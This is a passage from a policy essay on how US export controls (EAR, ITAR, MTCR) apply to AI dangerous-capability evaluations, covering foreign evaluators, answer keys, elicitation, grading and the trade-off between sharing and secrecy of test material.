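The Canadian often needs no license under the EAR because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, the 43-member arrangement on chemical and biological weapons. An EAR exception also covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefense. ITAR has exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Both departments can authorize repeated transfers to named people for several years. A company that plans ahead therefore doesn't need a new license for every conversation.

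A British or Canadian specialist who sees only EAR information therefore poses less of a problem than the three-way choice suggests. But Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a company can't always tell in advance which regulations will cover a model's answer. The company may have to exclude Chinese staff from tests designed to produce weapons information, even if they can use the model for other work.

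The EAR's ban on US persons supporting weapons programs could also affect evaluators. CSET notes that "US person" includes anyone in the United States. The ban therefore covers a Canadian evaluator in San Francisco, even though she counts as a foreign person when she receives controlled information. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a researcher who gets a model to describe steps toward a weapon might seem to be helping design it. They think this shouldn't count as assistance, and a prosecutor would struggle to identify a weapons program that the researcher knew she was helping. Official guidance would still reassure researchers, who face prison if they're wrong.

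There is little public evidence of how often these rules have changed a test. No company is known to have been penalized over a test, and nobody has published a comparison of mixed-nationality teams with all-American ones. The best sign of a practical problem is a letter to the White House from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane (2025) asked the Commerce and State Departments to give general permission for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, or to confirm that companies don't need it. Lehane gave no example of a delayed test and also asked for lighter regulation in many unrelated areas.

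Bloomfield and colleagues propose two remedies. The departments would first publish guidance in which they explain which licenses to use, promise quick decisions and confirm that genuine evaluations don't violate the rule on US persons. They would then create narrow exemptions for approved organizations. These might cover only specialists from low-risk countries and require screening, audits and records that officials could inspect.

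Companies can already do some of this through technology control plans, which firms in other industries use to set out who may see controlled information and under what conditions. Just Security suggests that an AI company's plan should require logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The company would vet people who run weapons or hacking evaluations more closely than ordinary staff. Vetting doesn't replace a license where the law requires one, but it limits how many people need one.

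Neither exemption is known to exist yet. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote computing mentions no relief for safety testing. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry, which makes detailed guidance less likely.

Export controls can also encourage testing, because a company that may be liable for its model's answers has a reason to find out what the model will reveal. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive while making the tests easier to run.

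### A missile test in four parts

An evaluation consists of the questions, the answer key, the methods for drawing out the model's best performance, and the published score. Suppose an American company wants to know how much its model could help design a missile's guidance system. A retired missile engineer in California writes 100 problems with solutions, and a British specialist in the company's London office will help run the test.

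Most of the questions could probably go to London without a license. A request to design a system that meets a stated goal doesn't explain how to design it, and a problem from a university course is exempt. A question becomes riskier as the engineer adds detail. If she includes unpublished measurements from a real guidance system for the model to analyze, the question itself may be technical data.

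The answer key is the part most likely to need a license. It records correct solutions to design problems, and the engineer may draw on unpublished knowledge. It doesn't matter that the company has no plans to build a missile, because eCFR's *§ 120.43 Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research* defines development to include "all stages prior to serial production", among them design research and analysis.

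Grading creates a second answer key. A model's solution may be wrong, but once the engineer marks it correct, the British specialist has a design that an expert has approved. The company could avoid this by sending London only the total score, though the specialist then couldn't check the grading.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, using methods such as careful prompts, additional software, further training and repeated attempts. A method that works equally well on tax law isn't required for a missile, so ITAR probably doesn't restrict explaining it. A prompt that leads the model through an unpublished design procedure is more likely to be restricted because, like an answer key, it discloses technical details.

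Elicitation could also involve a defense service, because ITAR covers help as well as documents. Berkeley Lab's export guidance lists instruction, skills training and consulting as forms of technical assistance. If the engineer teaches her colleague how to run the test, she is helping him measure a model, but explaining why the model's guidance design would fail and how to correct it is much closer to the Long March review. ITAR would require permission if that explanation counted as helping a foreign person with a missile's design, though it's unclear whether it would when nobody intends to build one. Sending the answer key is more clearly a defense service, because eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* includes giving a foreign person any controlled technical data.

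The published score is the safest part because a statement that the model solved 62 of the 100 problems contains no design information. Even for actual military items, ITAR excludes general descriptions from technical data. An attacker could still use the score to choose a model, and a breakdown by problem to see where that model is most useful. A company therefore has reason to be careful, but it could probably publish both legally.

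Controls would apply differently to hacking evaluations, whose elicitation methods may include software that finds and exploits flaws. Such software could fall under the controls on intrusion software. China's draft list would restrict AI-assisted techniques for finding software flaws, though Xinhua reports that techniques already published in papers or open-source releases would be exempt.

### Test stands, simulators and question sets

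Engineers run a rocket engine on a test stand to measure its performance, and they use the results to improve the next version. AI developers use evaluations in much the same way. A developer could use an evaluation's answer key to train its model on the missile problems the model got wrong. The developer could also use the key to check whether it had removed missile knowledge from the model.

A test stand is a large physical object, and the MTCR can control it by the thrust of the engines it can hold. A question set fits in an email and has no comparable measurement. The number of questions is a poor measure of danger, since one specific question about a weapon may reveal more than a thousand general ones. Officials might try using the score a model must reach, but the score depends on how evaluators run the test.

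Repeated attempts show why. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, the model has a 10% chance of succeeding on one attempt and about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The 88% figure matters only if an attacker could recognize the correct answer without the answer key. An engineer might be able to do so by testing each design in a simulation, but an amateur might not know which of the 20 designs would work.

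A control list could specify the number of attempts, as the MTCR specifies the conditions for measuring range, but there is no agreed evaluation procedure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking capabilities all lack agreed evaluation methods. Under the framework, a government center would develop these methods later, together with the companies it evaluates.

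Simulation software seems a closer match in two respects, since it is also easy to copy and the MTCR's entry for it has no numerical limit. But a missile simulator calculates how a missile behaves, while the missile evaluation measures what a model knows. An engineer can't use the evaluation to find out whether a guidance system works unless the answer key contains that information. The MTCR's existing controls on technology therefore fit the dangerous part of an evaluation better than its entries for test equipment do.

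### Sharing dangerous tests across borders

Companies and governments shared some tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly through separate arrangements. These exchanges have no known complete public record. Bloomfield and colleagues report that American developers regularly used outside evaluators, including private firms and the British government's institute. The British institute's early access to Mythos and Singapore's enclave test of a Google model, both described earlier, depended on the companies' consent.

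SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says Anthropic's early handling of Mythos gave defenders time to find and strengthen exposed systems, but calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company's choice. When Fable followed two months later, officials informally raised concerns about its safeguards. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut out foreign nationals, which left no time to ask foreign institutes whether their tests had found the same weakness.

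People who favor wider sharing point out that a model released in one country can do harm in every country. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international work on evaluations. Its criteria include whether harm crosses borders and whether some governments lack the capacity to act alone. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the U.S. government's AI testing center evaluate biological design tools with support from the international network of AI safety institutes.

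In research on DNA synthesis, for example, specialists at American, British and Swiss institutions found that AI could help people get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and they helped repair the weakness. A purely American team might have found the weakness too, but the repair was useful to suppliers everywhere.

Some governments may not want to depend on others for evaluations. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* argues that Australia should be able to evaluate these dangers itself. Independent tests would provide a check on American and British results, but they would also put more answer keys in more places where someone could steal them.

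That risk is the main argument for secrecy. A leaked answer key could help a weapon maker directly, and a leaked question set could end up in training data and make later scores meaningless. Lehane asks Congress and the administration to protect sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily give the American testing center from public records requests. Without that protection, a company might decline to share its most worrying results. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on some of the biological data that AI developers could use. Similar controls might also suit the most hazardous test material.

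Even justified secrecy has drawbacks. The Law Reform Institute's hidden categories protect the public, but readers have to take its findings on trust. Voluntary secrecy is easier to defend than a government ban on discussing research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the US Constitution significantly limits the government's ability to classify AI research.

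The argument for secrecy is strongest for answer keys and detailed transcripts, and weak for scores and general testing methods. An institute could test a foreign company's model inside a secure enclave and release only the score and a description of the procedure. Experts from both countries would still occasionally need to inspect some of the hidden material, because an enclave can prove which program ran but not that the answer key is right.

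Members of the Australia Group, who already share control lists for dangerous biological materials, could agree on terms for those inspections. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* points to the group as a forum for coordination on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Members could agree on licenses for named evaluators, though the United States would also have to change its ITAR rules for the most sensitive information. China is outside the group and promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If each side made exceptions only for its own partners, American and Chinese evaluators would still have trouble comparing tests for the same danger.
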